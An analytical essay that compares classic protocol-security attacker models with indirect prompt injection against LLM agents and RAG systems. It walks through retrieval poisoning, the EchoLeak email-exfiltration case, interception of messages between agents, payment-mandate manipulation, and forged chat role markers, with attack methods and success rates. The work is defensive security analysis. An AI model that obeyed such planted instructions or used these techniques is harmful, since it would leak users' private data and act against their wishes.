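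| Security goal | What counts as a leak | Calendar on request | 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolev-Yao secrecy | The attacker can derive the secret | Insecure | Secure |
| Explicit secrecy | Secret data flows directly to the attacker | Insecure | Secure |
| Noninterference | Anything he sees depends on the secret | Insecure | Insecure |
| Relative security | He can tell apart secrets that the reference agent keeps indistinguishable | Secure | Insecure |

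Dolev-Yao secrecy is less useful in both cases. It counts the calendar as leaked, just as it did the number Alice sent to her landlord, and it misses the leak of information about her notes because neither number contains the notes. Protocol researchers have stricter definitions, based on whether an attacker can tell two secrets apart, that would catch the second case. But these would still reject the calendar assistant unless the analyst added an exception, because they don't compare the agent with one that ignores Mallory's instructions.

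## What the attacker can see, block and know

The attacker in the 1983 Dolev-Yao model can read, block, alter, replay and send messages on the network, and he knows the protocol. Whether Mallory has these powers is easier to check than anything about the language model. If he has only written a document, he lacks most of them or has them in a weaker form.

| Power | The saboteur | The author of a document |
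|---|---|---|
| Read | Every message on the network | Only what reaches his own server or mailbox |
| Block | Any message | Nothing directly, but his text can crowd out other documents |
| Alter | Any message, as far as the cryptography allows | His own text, and pages that strangers may edit |
| Replay | Any old message | Nothing to gain, since the system may fetch his text repeatedly anyway |
| Send | Anything he can derive, to anyone, at any time | Any text, but the agent may never retrieve it |
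| Know the protocol | Completely | Anything from everything to very little |

### The powers one at a time

Mallory can't see Alice's conversation with her assistant, so he usually writes his instruction without knowing what task it will interrupt. He may learn something later from his server log, which records when an agent fetches his page. Liang and colleagues inferred the topics of users' queries from the links that agents followed.

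He can't block anyone's messages either, but he can sometimes get a similar effect in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system retrieves a fixed number of passages from a database and gives them to a language model along with the question. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) planted five passages for each question in a system that gives the model five. In five of the eight attacks they tried on a basic version of this system, more than 90 percent of the passages that reached the model were planted. The honest passages were still in the database, but few reached the model. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also lists attacks in which planted text makes the system refuse to answer.

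Mallory can alter other people's text only where a site allows it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's documents. Replay gives Mallory nothing useful, because an injected instruction has no date to fake. Denning and Sacco's attack needed an old message that the recipient would accept as new. One planted document can also serve many attacks, since the system may retrieve it whenever someone asks a related question.

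Of the Dolev-Yao saboteur's powers, sending messages is the closest match to what Mallory can do. Mallory can write whatever he likes, and his text can claim to come from someone else. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that text presented as an order from a system administrator often worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but mostly failed on GPT-5. Unlike the saboteur, Mallory can't choose when his message arrives or who receives it, because the assistant's software decides what the assistant reads.

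### Getting the document retrieved

Alice named the page she wanted summarised, so Mallory's text was certain to reach her assistant. If she only asks a question, a retriever has to select his text from everything else available. A typical retriever converts the question $Q$ and each passage $T$ into lists of numbers, $f(Q)$ and $g(T)$, which represent their meaning. It then gives the language model the $k$ passages in the database $\mathcal{D}$ that score highest on similarity:

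$$\mathcal{E}(Q;\mathcal{D}) = \text{the } k \text{ passages } T \in \mathcal{D} \text{ with the largest } \mathrm{Sim}(f(Q), g(T)).$$

The Dolev-Yao model has no retrieval step. An honest participant may receive any message the attacker can derive, and the analyst must assume it receives the most damaging one. For retrieved documents, Zou and colleagues derived two conditions that a planted passage $P$ must meet. $\Gamma$ denotes the set of planted passages, and $R$ denotes the answer the attacker wants.

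- Retrieval: $P \in \mathcal{E}(Q;\mathcal{D} \cup \Gamma)$, so $P$ must be among the top $k$ passages for the question.
- Generation: when the model reads $P$ as context for $Q$, it must answer $R$.

The obedience rule is a version of the generation condition, with an instruction in place of an answer. No Dolev-Yao rule corresponds to the retrieval condition. A symbolic model couldn't calculate the similarity scores, because it discards the wording they depend on. It could only let the retriever return any passage at all, which again assumes that Mallory can always deliver his text.

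The two conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question is easy to retrieve but doesn't lead the model to the false answer. PoisonedRAG, the 2024 attack that introduced the conditions, therefore joins two pieces of text, one to meet each condition. The attacker chooses a question, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and a false answer, such as "Tim Cook", then plants a few passages that support that answer in the database. The attacker can't read the database or query the language model and, in the harder of the two settings it tests, can't query the retriever either.

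In that setting, five planted passages per question produced the false answer for 97 percent of the target questions, in a database with 2,681,468 other passages. PoisonedRAG's passages make false claims and contain no instructions, so the attack isn't strictly indirect prompt injection. But an instruction planted in a database has to be retrieved in the same way, and the experiment suggests that this can be easy to achieve for an attacker who knows the question.

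Unlike many commercial systems, the one in that experiment had no reranker, a second model that reads each candidate passage together with the question and improves the candidates' order. Yang and colleagues had a retriever fetch 100 candidates and a reranker choose five. They trained the reranker only on harmless text. They also attached the question to every candidate, so that planted passages no longer gained an advantage by copying it. The table shows how often the attacker's answer appeared when Llama3-8B answered questions from the Natural Questions dataset.

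| Attack | Without reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| CorruptRAG, which presents the true answer as outdated | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| New attack, no access to the reranker | 91.8% | 63.0% |
| New attack, with the reranker's weights | 82.2% | 72.2% |

Injected instructions almost stopped working because hardly any reached Llama3-8B, which was no better at resisting them than before. This benefit depends on the attacker not adapting. Yang and colleagues wrote passages to suit a reranker's preferences, for example by stating the false answer at once and staying on the subject, and recovered most of the attack's lost success. An attacker with the reranker's weights still succeeded 58.6 percent of the time with a single planted passage.

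In all of these attacks, the attacker knows the question in advance. Mallory often doesn't, and has to write something the system will retrieve for questions he can only guess at. Xu and colleagues count 64 attack papers, 31 of which cover attacks aimed at unknown future queries or unknown database contents. Only 2 of the 56 defence papers and 1 of the 15 evaluation studies address such attacks.

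### What more knowledge is worth

A Dolev-Yao attacker can send only what he can derive from his knowledge $K$. Knowledge of the system helps less than one might expect in attacks on language models.

The last two rows of the table come close to a direct test of whether knowing the reranker's weights helps the attacker, because both versions of the attack start from the same text and only one uses the weights to refine it. Using the weights raised the success rate from 63.0 to 72.2 percent on Natural Questions and from 40.6 to 53.0 percent on a second dataset. On a third, the rate fell from 73.2 to 72.8 percent.

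Hofer and colleagues compared attacks on tool-using agents by attackers who have the target model's weights and attackers who can only query it. They used 80 task pairs from AgentDojo, pairing five user tasks with four malicious goals in each of the benchmark's four domains. The attacker with the weights adjusted meaningless strings around the injected instruction, token by token, to make the model more likely to agree to it. The query-only attacker used GPT-5 to write injections and revise them based on the target's responses.

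Against Qwen3-4B, the attacker who could only query the model succeeded in 45.2 percent of attempts, compared with 24.1 percent for the attacker who had the weights. The two attackers also used different methods, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having the weights. A better indication is that the attacker with the weights did no worse after replacing the calculated changes with random ones. On two of the domains, the success rate was about 33 percent with random changes and 25 percent with calculated ones.

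GPT-5 was much harder to attack. The query-only method succeeded in under 5 percent of attempts, but with four independent tries per task pair, it succeeded at least once on 30 percent of the pairs. Most of the injections that worked on GPT-5 looked like ordinary content for the task, such as payment details on a bill the user had asked the agent to deal with, and didn't try to override the user.

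Hofer and colleagues also tested attackers who didn't know the user's task. They developed a single injection on 18 training pairs from three of the domains and used it everywhere. On Qwen3-4B, they did as well overall as attackers who knew each task, with 45.2 and 44.6 percent success. On GPT-5, their success fell to zero in the travel domain, which they hadn't trained on. So Mallory may not need to see Alice's request, but against a stronger model he probably needs a rough idea of what she uses her assistant for.

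Knowing one model well was little help against a different company's model. Hofer and colleagues tried the strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B on other models. The strings succeeded in 22 to 36 percent of attempts on larger Qwen models, less than 2 percent on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and up to 7.7 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers didn't run this test on the injections that GPT-5 had written in plain English, which might transfer better.

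All this is hard to represent with a set $K$ and fixed rules for deriving messages. Attackers gained most from being able to practise on the target model and from having a capable model to write the injections. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5 as the writer of the general-purpose injection, success on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2 to 10.7 percent, with the same access to the target. The Dolev-Yao attacker already derives everything derivable without effort, so practice and skill can't be represented in that model.

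The agent can also supply details that the attacker doesn't know. Hofer and colleagues point out that the agent's context usually already contains the tool formats and other details an attack needs, so the attacker can leave them for the model to fill in. The Dolev-Yao saboteur, by contrast, has to construct every message himself.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how few powers an attacker may need. Copilot, an assistant for office workers, answers questions by searching the user's email, files and chats. Aim Labs, a security research team, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June.

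The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions. Later, the employee asked Copilot an unrelated question. Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the instructions, putting confidential data into a web address in its answer. The employee's software contacted that address automatically, which sent the data to the attacker's server.

Microsoft's assessment, published in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025), classes the attack as possible over a network, with no privileges and no action by the user, and rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. "Network" here means only that the attacker can act remotely. He didn't intercept, block or change anyone's messages, and he had no access to Copilot, which only employees could use. He needed a server to receive the result and the ability to send an email.

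The attacker also needed Copilot to retrieve the email, a step the Dolev-Yao model would have treated as guaranteed. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that Copilot would retrieve an email on one subject only for questions close to that subject. The team didn't know how Copilot's retriever worked. They wrote one long email with sections on many workplace topics and repeated the instructions in each, expecting the system to split it into separate passages. Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no success rate.

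Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack as needing no clicks, but they assume that the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally. The attacker has to wait for the victim to do so, just as Dolev and Yao's saboteur has to wait when an attack depends on user A starting a conversation.

The EchoLeak attacker didn't need to know what he was stealing. He asked in his email for the most sensitive information in the context, and the model selected it. In Alice's case, the obedience rule required Mallory to name the label $\mathsf{acct}$. To cover EchoLeak, the rule would have to let the attacker ask for items by description, and therefore for anything the assistant can find.

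Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real customer, so it shows what an attacker can do but not how often such attacks happen. But Willison (2025) calls it a variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". Those products all combined private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. None of these three conditions gives the attacker any control over the network.

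### Intercepting messages between agents

Some attacks on agents do use the Dolev-Yao saboteur's powers literally. Agents that work together send each other messages, which may travel between servers. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack called Agent-in-the-Middle. The attacker intercepts every message sent to one agent, and a language model uses those messages to write instructions for that agent, revising the instructions as the conversation develops. The attacker knows the task but not which models the agents use or how they are connected, so he knows less about the protocol than the saboteur does.

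The experiments used groups of GPT-4o agents in four arrangements and two software frameworks. The attacker tried either to cause a specific change, such as adding a function to a program to scan the names of the user's files, or to make the agents refuse the task. The attack succeeded more than 40 percent of the time in every combination, and more than 70 percent in most. Adding the function succeeded at least 73.1 percent of the time. Changing the answers to multiple-choice questions was harder, perhaps because the other agents could notice a wrong answer.

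*Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a subtler attack called MAST. The attacker controls some of the links between agents and rewrites messages over several rounds. Each rewritten message must stay close to the original in meaning and style, so that a language model checking for tampering is less likely to detect the change. Success rates ranged from 71.8 to 95.3 percent across six sets of tasks and three arrangements of agents. These figures somewhat overstate the attack's effectiveness, because MAST selects its own goal for each task and can select an achievable one.

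Both studies assume the interception rather than carrying it out on a real network. If the connections between agents are properly encrypted, or all the agents run inside one program, the attacker may have nothing to intercept. The 1983 description of the attacker is accurate for agents on different servers with unprotected links.

Even there, control of the messages accounts for only part of the success. MAST's rewriting model had learned from many simulated attacks which changes work. Without that training, the same control over the links gave success rates of 32 to 36 percent, compared with 75 to 90 percent for the full system. The agents also have to believe or obey what they receive. The 1983 saboteur could stop the work by dropping messages, whereas the attacker in Agent-in-the-Middle persuades an agent to refuse.

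### Whether the extra powers do any harm

The Dolev-Yao model gives the attacker powers he doesn't need for indirect prompt injection. This is harmless for proving secrecy as Dolev and Yao define it, because a proof against a stronger attacker also covers a weaker one, provided that the model includes every way the attacker's text can reach the agent.

The assumption that the attacker reads all traffic can make an insecure system look secure under some definitions of security. In Dongol's relative security, for example, a leak counts only if the attacker couldn't have learned as much from an agent that never obeys injected text. Suppose Alice's assistant emails her account number to her landlord over an unencrypted connection, and an injection makes it send the number to Mallory as well. An attacker who reads all traffic would have seen the first email, so he learns nothing new from the injection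 and the assistant passes. But the real Mallory sees only his own mailbox, so he learns the number from the injection and the assistant fails.

Overstating the attacker's powers also hides differences in risk, as the obedience rule does. An analyst who assumes that Mallory's text always reaches the model will rate a system with a reranker as no safer than one without, even though the reranker stopped nearly all the simple injected instructions. The assumption is still a sensible precaution, because much of that protection disappeared once attackers tailored their text to the reranker.

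The larger problem may be that defenders who see a network attacker as the main threat put their effort into the wrong defence. They would reasonably start by securing connections and monitoring traffic, but neither would have stopped EchoLeak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. An email with hidden instructions made the agent find private data in the user's inbox and send it to the attacker's website. The request came from the service's own servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might not have seen it.

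Defences against an author like Mallory must act on what enters the database, what the retriever selects, or where the agent can send data. Researchers have neglected the first. By Xu and colleagues' count, 42 of the 64 attack papers mainly work by planting text before retrieval, while only 4 of the 56 defence papers mainly protect the database itself. The Dolev-Yao model probably didn't cause that imbalance, but an analysis that assumes every document has already been delivered gives researchers no reason to correct it.

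## What encryption and signatures can and cannot guarantee

Mallory can get Alice's account number even if cryptography is perfect, as Dolev and Yao assume. Her assistant connects to Mallory's site over HTTPS, and the site's certificate confirms that it has reached his server. HTTPS also stops anyone else from reading or changing the page in transit, so the page arrives exactly as Mallory wrote it, with his instruction in it. The email in which the assistant sends him the account number is encrypted too.

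Mallory never attacks the cryptography, so stronger cryptography wouldn't stop him. He could even sign the page, and the valid signature would show that the instruction came from him.

### Integrity, origin, authority and truth

When people call a message "authentic" or "trusted", they may mean any of four things:

- Integrity: nobody has changed the text since the sender protected it.
- Origin: the text comes from the party named as its sender.
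- Authority: that party is entitled to have the agent do what the text asks.
- Truth: what the text states is correct.

A valid signature provides integrity and origin, as long as the signer has kept the key secret. Origin here means only that the signer signed this exact text, which someone else may have written.

Authorisation logics, which computer scientists use to work out who may do what, separate origin from authority explicitly. In one of them, "A says s" means that A has asserted or requested s, and control has its own definition:

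$$A \text{ controls } s \;\equiv\; (A \text{ says } s) \supset s.$$

A controls s if A saying s is enough to make others accept it. Mallory's signature can establish that Mallory says to send him the number, but not that he controls what the assistant sends, because someone with authority over the assistant would have to grant him that control. The obedience rule in effect gives every author control over everything the assistant can do.

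Authority also depends on the subject. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) turns ordinary agent benchmarks into tests of prompt injection. It counts text that a task relies on as an attack only if the text aims at something its owner has no right to claim or decide. A job applicant may describe their qualifications in a CV, but may not tell the recruiter's agent to hire them. A company may change the amount on its own invoice, but an unrelated email that changes the amount is an attack, even if both carry valid signatures. One response can also mix text from several owners. An inbox search returns messages from many senders, but the encrypted connection authenticates only the mail server.

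Signatures do even less to guarantee that a claim is true. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) asked a coding agent to choose between two software packages, one of which had a false claim about the other in its description. In one pair, the description said the rival's developers had frozen it, although the rival had 69 times as many weekly downloads and a release 14 months more recent. The publisher posted the claim openly under its own account and gave no instructions. The agent chose the package with the false claim in all 72 pairs. When the researchers added a valid signature, it still did so in 69, and half of its replies cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. How often other models accepted the claim ranged from never to almost always.

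Louck and colleagues propose checking whether a publisher is entitled to make claims about a given package. A registry can look up who owns the package without determining whether the claim is true. In its most selective form, this check stopped 130 of 131 attacks that otherwise succeeded and changed none of 348 honest choices. It doesn't stop a publisher from lying about its own package.

### A valid signature on the wrong purchase

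Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets AI agents buy things for people and records what the user has authorised in signed documents called mandates. One mandate goes to the merchant and another to the companies handling the payment. Both contain the same hash, a short fingerprint, of the checkout that the merchant has signed. If anyone tries to use the payment mandate for a different checkout, the hashes don't match and verification fails. A user who won't be present for the purchase can sign an open mandate with limits, such as a maximum price. The agent later signs the final mandates with its own key, and the other parties check that they are within the limits.

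In *Beyond the Mandate* (August 2026), Aviv, Gandh and colleagues looked for threats to the protocol's current version. They divided a purchase into five phases, from setting up keys to storing receipts, and described five ways to deploy the software. They then worked through the seven layers of MAESTRO, a framework for finding threats to AI agents. For each threat, they recorded who could attack, at what point, with what access and for what purpose. Like Dolev and Yao, they assumed nobody could forge a signature.

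Of the 48 threats they found, 13 involve software or directories that participants wrongly trust, nine involve misused signing authority, nine involve replayed or mismatched transaction data, and seven involve inadequate records. The other ten are what they call semantic manipulation, where the system creates or accepts a mandate whose effect differs from what the user intended. These include hostile tool descriptions, tampered tool arguments and a summary on the user's screen that doesn't match the signed data.

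The first of the ten is poisoning before signing, in which hostile text reaches the agent while it is still preparing the mandate. One demonstration combines this with two other weaknesses:

1. A user asks for one camera costing at most $50 and won't be present for the purchase.
2. The merchant's terms state that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80. Its quote tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee.
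3. The agent's software turns this into an open mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on who gets paid. A second agent should object, but an update to its prompt lets it accept deviations that seem justified.
4. The user sees the $80 limit described as headroom, gets no warning and approves the mandate.
5. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera, and the agent signs the final mandates.

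Every signature is valid, and the price is within the signed limit. The mandate accurately records what the user approved, but the merchant's text determined what the agent asked them to approve. Proofs made with tools such as Tamarin can miss this because, as Aviv and colleagues point out, they may cover the signed documents but not how the agent came to write them.

The attack also needs a weakened second agent and a user who overlooks the higher limit. Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed, so we can't tell from the demonstration how often such attacks would work in practice. A separate threat-modelling tool produced 124 entries that all matched items on their list, which is some evidence that the list is reasonably complete, although the tool worked from the same description of the protocol.

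To prevent this attack, they would have ordinary software reject any limit above the one the user gave. The approval screen would show the exact maximum and make clear when the mandate doesn't restrict the payee. The merchant's text could still provide a price, but could not be grounds for raising a limit. They don't propose a stronger signature scheme as a remedy.

### Putting secrets in the prompt

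Some researchers have tried to authenticate instructions inside the prompt, so that the model can distinguish the user's text from someone else's. An attacker can copy ordinary delimiters because they contain no secret, so these schemes use markers that the attacker shouldn't be able to guess.

*Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) used one language model to replace "delete" in the user's instructions with the invented word "toeowx". A second model was meant to issue a real deletion command only when it read that word, and to treat a plain "delete" as an error. No attack succeeded in Suo's small tests, but the attackers only sent plain deletion commands. "Toeowx" works like a password rather than a signature because it doesn't depend on the rest of the message. Anyone who learns it can put it in their own message.

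*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a stronger secret. For each query, the software generates five new tags with HMAC, a standard method for computing a short code from a message and a secret key. One tag encloses the user's instruction and another the retrieved text. The model may answer every instruction it finds, but it has to put its answer to the user inside a third tag, its answers to anyone else inside a fourth, and its reasoning inside the fifth. Ordinary code then extracts only the answer meant for the user.

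With GPT-3.5, no attack tailored to this defence succeeded. With Llama 3, tailored attacks succeeded 26 to 34 percent of the time on a set of general tasks, but none did on a separate test of tool use. The attacker instructed the model, which had the secret tag, to put his answer in the authorised section, so he didn't have to guess the tag. Z got $M$ in a similar way, by getting B, who had the right key, to decrypt it.

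The researchers also removed parts of the defence to see which mattered most. With GPT-3.5, tailored attacks succeeded 6 to 18 percent of the time without the secret tags, and 34 to 56 percent without the written policy for sorting the answers. Most of the protection therefore came from the model following instructions, the ability that prompt injection exploits.

Later tests of defences based on secrets have been discouraging. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that its attacks bypassed DataSentinel, which uses a hidden signal to detect injections, in every case. In the *MetaPI* tests, Wang and colleagues used a language model to revise each injection up to 12 times. Across three benchmarks, the attacks succeeded 44 to 50 percent of the time without a defence, 29 to 44 percent against DataSentinel, and 20 to 38 percent when random markers, new for each run, enclosed the retrieved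 text. The markers helped, but attackers who couldn't forge them still often succeeded.

A real signature check takes a public key $pk$, a message $m$ and a signature $\sigma$, and returns yes or no:

$$V(pk, m, \sigma) \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Mallory can choose any message, but no wording will make $V$ accept a signature he has forged. A language model's decision depends on everything in its context, including the message, so Mallory can word the message to try to persuade the model to accept it. Good test results show how the model handled the wordings that researchers tried, but they don't guarantee that it will handle the next one correctly.

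*Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) moves part of the defense into ordinary code. The application signs each segment of the prompt along with a label, such as "trusted" or "untrusted", and a gateway rejects any prompt with an invalid signature. This rules out forged labels, but even when Mallory's page is correctly labeled, the model still has to handle the page according to that label. In Peh's tests, the attack success rate fell from 86.7 percent to zero across 300 cases, but those tests didn't include indirect injection.

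### When ordinary code does the checking

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested code that controls what a model may read from its memory and what it may delete. The code admits a stored record only if it has a valid HMAC, is recent and hasn't been used before. In 750 trials with forged, altered, outdated, reused or unsigned records, it rejected every record before the model saw it. Leong stresses that the checks work this way by construction, so the result shows that the software functions correctly but doesn't measure its resistance to a determined attacker.

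Deleting a file also required a token for a particular folder. The code issued this token in advance and never showed it to the model. Three models made 83 attempts to delete something outside the permitted folder, and the code refused them all. In 34 of these attempts, the model used a link inside the folder that led outside it. A check that compared only the text of file paths would have allowed all 34.

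Leong then had a legitimate tool sign text that contained a hostile instruction. In 42 trials the instruction was to delete something inside the permitted folder, and the deletion went through in 31 of them. The signature was valid and the token covered the folder, but nobody entitled to request the deletion had requested it. Leong writes that authentication establishes "who signed a record, not whether its content carries authority."

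Code therefore enforces a rule reliably, but someone has to write the rule that determines who has authority. A runtime monitor could keep Alice's list of approved addresses and add a new one only if she has signed a request naming it. The signature identifies Alice, but her control over the list comes from the rule. As in the camera example, if the assistant drafts the request after reading Mallory's page, Alice has to see the exact address before she signs.

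Some recent designs apply such rules across many steps. In *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026), every prompt derived from a signed original inherits its prohibitions. If the original forbids access to passwords, a later prompt can't restore that access, whatever the model writes. *MemLineage* (2026) describes software that verifies the signature on each memory entry and looks up the entry's trust label. Before a sensitive action, the software checks these labels itself rather than relying on the model's account of which entries it used.

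### The attacks that cryptography stops

Without encrypted connections, anyone on the network could insert Mallory's instruction into any page the assistant fetched. Encryption limits Mallory to what a web attacker or gadget attacker can do, and other measures limit him further.

| Measure | Attacks it stops | Attacks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connections to websites | Changes to honest pages in transit | Hostile pages, and hostile comments on honest pages |
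| Authenticated messages between agents | Rewriting by someone on the network | Hostile text that an honest agent reads and passes on |
| Integrity codes on stored documents | Changes made after storage | Documents that were already hostile |
| Lists of trusted sources | Text on Mallory's own site | Strangers' text on listed sites |
| Signed tool descriptions | Impostor tools and unauthorised changes | Hostile descriptions by the signer, and hostile text in a genuine tool's results |

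Authenticating messages would defeat Agent-in-the-Middle and MAST, the two attacks on messages between agents, if the attacker controls only the links. In *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025) encrypt users' private documents and attach an HMAC code to every public one, partly to prevent poisoning of the database. The codes stop someone who can alter the storage but doesn't have the key. But if an administrator accepts a document from Mallory, the system gives it a valid code like any other.

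Tool descriptions need protection because agents read them to decide which tool to use. AP2 doesn't require signatures on AgentCards, the documents in which agents list their addresses and abilities, so an attacker may be able to alter them at the source, in transit or in a cache. In another demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a competitor registers a tool called "checkout.quote_v2" alongside the genuine "checkout.quote". The fake tool returns correct prices, so nothing looks wrong, but it receives the details of other companies' transactions. Tying each tool name to a single server prevents this. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) similarly protects individual tool requests, with code that rejects any request that has expired, breaks a policy or carries an invalid signature.

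Lists of trusted sources depend on cryptography too, because a list is useless if anyone can impersonate a site on it. But a list that excludes Mallory's website doesn't keep out a hotel review he posts on a listed travel site, because the site's certificate covers the whole page. AuthGraph, a defence that checks which tool supplied each value an agent uses, has the same weakness. Louck and colleagues quote the AuthGraph paper's warning that poisoned data from a trusted tool passes the check because it "genuinely originates from the expected tool."

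Sites could reduce this problem by telling the agent who wrote each piece of text. Package registries already record who published every entry, but the agent usually receives the description without that information. If the agent received authorship information, code could treat a hotel's own prices differently from a stranger's review. It couldn't just discard the reviews, because Alice may want to know what other guests thought, and most of them are strangers to her, as Mallory is.

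## Whether the agent keeps instructions and data apart

Even if every site told Alice's assistant who had written each piece of text, the assistant would still have to treat Mallory's hotel review only as information about the hotel, never as an instruction. Protocol designers have a proven remedy for a similar problem, in which recipients confuse one kind of message content with another. Agent developers use a similar-looking remedy, but the proof doesn't cover it.

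### A random number accepted as a key

In a type flaw, a recipient accepts a message field meant as one kind of thing as another. Li, Yang and Huang (2005), in *On Preventing Type Flaw Attacks on Security Protocols*, give an example from a protocol by Neuman and Stubblebine, in which A and B get a shared key from a server:

1. A sends B her name and a fresh random number, $N_A$.
2. B sends the server $\{A, N_A, T_B\}_{K_{BS}}$, where $T_B$ is a timestamp and $K_{BS}$ is a key that B shares with the server. B also sends a random number of its own, $N_B$, unencrypted.
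3. The server creates a session key $K$ and sends A two encrypted packages. One tells A the key. The other, $\{A, K, T_B\}_{K_{BS}}$, is for B.
4. A forwards B's package, together with $N_B$ encrypted under $K$.

The packages that B creates in step 2 and receives in step 4 each contain a name, a value and a timestamp, encrypted under the same key. An attacker, Z, can therefore send B the name A and a number he has chosen, $N_Z$. He intercepts B's message to the server and sends the package $\{A, N_Z, T_B\}_{K_{BS}}$ straight back to B, with $N_B$ encrypted under $N_Z$. B decrypts the package, finds $N_Z$ where the session key should be, and accepts it as a secret key shared with A, although Z knows it.

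Heather, Lowe and Schneider (2003), in *How to prevent type flaw attacks on security protocols*, proved that tagging each field with its intended type prevents all attacks of this kind. In the example, B's package would then contain $(\mathsf{nonce}, N_Z)$, where "nonce" means a random number used once. In step 4, B expects a field tagged "shared key", so B rejects the package. Z can put any tag he likes on values he can read, but he can't change this one because it is inside the encryption.

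### What the tagging theorem assumes

Malladi and Alves-Foss restate the theorem and its assumptions in *How to prevent type-flaw guessing attacks on password protocols*. Under the theorem, the values in any run of a tagged protocol can be renamed to produce another possible run in which every tag is correct and the honest participants take the same steps. This holds even if the attacker put false tags on some values in the original run. So if an attack works with false tags, an equivalent attack works without them.

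The proof depends on what honest participants can check. If one of them accepts $(t, f)$ when $f$ isn't of type $t$, it must be checking only the tag. It would have accepted any other value with that tag, including one of the correct type, so the attacker gained nothing from the confusion. Tags don't prevent attacks that don't rely on type confusion, such as Lowe's attack on the Needham-Schroeder protocol.

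The theorem assumes perfect cryptography and honest participants who tag their own messages correctly and always check the tags they receive. An honest participant's part in a run is by definition a fixed template, including its tags, with values filled in. A participant who reads the tag "nonce" but uses the value as a key isn't following the template, so the theorem doesn't apply to that participant.

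Malladi and Alves-Foss also show what can happen if an attacker's data can turn into a tag. Their example is a login protocol in which each encrypted message ends with a numeric tag marking its place in the protocol. Suppose the encryption method lets someone cut off the end of an encrypted message without knowing the key, as some methods do. The attacker gives a participant, B, some data ending in the number 3. B adds the correct tag, 2, and encrypts the message. The attacker cuts off the 2 and sends the rest back to B, who accepts it as a message with the tag 3.

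Proofs of this kind cover only the choices that the model gives the attacker. Ceelen, Mauw and Radomirović point out in *Chosen-name Attacks* that the main verification frameworks had all overlooked type flaws that arise when the attacker can choose participants' names.

### Tags for language models

Developers tag an agent's input in several ways. The simplest is to put delimiters around retrieved text and tell the model that the text between them is data. Chat models also have a template, which uses special markers to show where each turn begins and ends and which role it belongs to. The usual roles are the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user, the assistant and the tools. Some developers also train the model to rank instructions by role, with the system first, then the user, then the assistant's own earlier text, and tool output last. Mallory's page reaches Alice's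 assistant as tool output, so under this ranking it shouldn't be able to override anything.

Two of the theorem's assumptions fail here. The first is that the attacker can't alter the tags. Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* that the role markers are tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) in the same sequence as the retrieved text. Nothing in this sequence does what the encryption around B's package does, so a page can contain text that looks like a marker.

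The second is that the recipient always checks the tag. In a tagged protocol, ordinary code compares the tag with the expected one and stops if they differ. A language model has no such step and only learns from examples to respond differently to text in different roles. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore classes every prompt-based or training-based defence it surveys as probabilistic.

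These assumptions can fail separately. Secret or signed tags address the first, but attackers who couldn't forge the tags still often succeeded.

### Forged role markers

Chang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *ChatInject*, tested what an attacker gains by forging role markers. They formatted ordinary injected instructions so that part of a tool's output looked like a new message from the system followed by one from the user. They also wrote longer injections containing an invented conversation in which a user explains why the malicious action is needed and the assistant agrees to do it. An attacker normally gets only one message to an agent and so can't persuade it gradually, but the invented conversation makes the persuasion appear to have happened already.

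They ran each injection with and without forged markers on the AgentDojo and InjecAgent benchmarks. The table shows average attack success rates for the six models whose templates are public.

| Injection | AgentDojo | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in plain text | 5.2% | 15.1% |
| Instruction with forged markers | 32.1% | 45.9% |
| Invented conversation in plain text | 20.0% | 7.7% |
| Invented conversation with forged markers | 39.0% | 52.3% |

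The averages combine very different results for individual models. On InjecAgent, plain instructions never worked on GLM-4.5, but the same instructions with forged markers worked 57.3 percent of the time. On Grok-2, the markers raised the success rate only from 16.5 to 17.7 percent. Chang and colleagues point out that Grok-2's template has only weak role markers, while models with short, explicit ones were more vulnerable to forgery. Grok-2 is only one model, but it makes sense that forging markers would help an attacker more when a model relies more on them to determine which instructions to follow.

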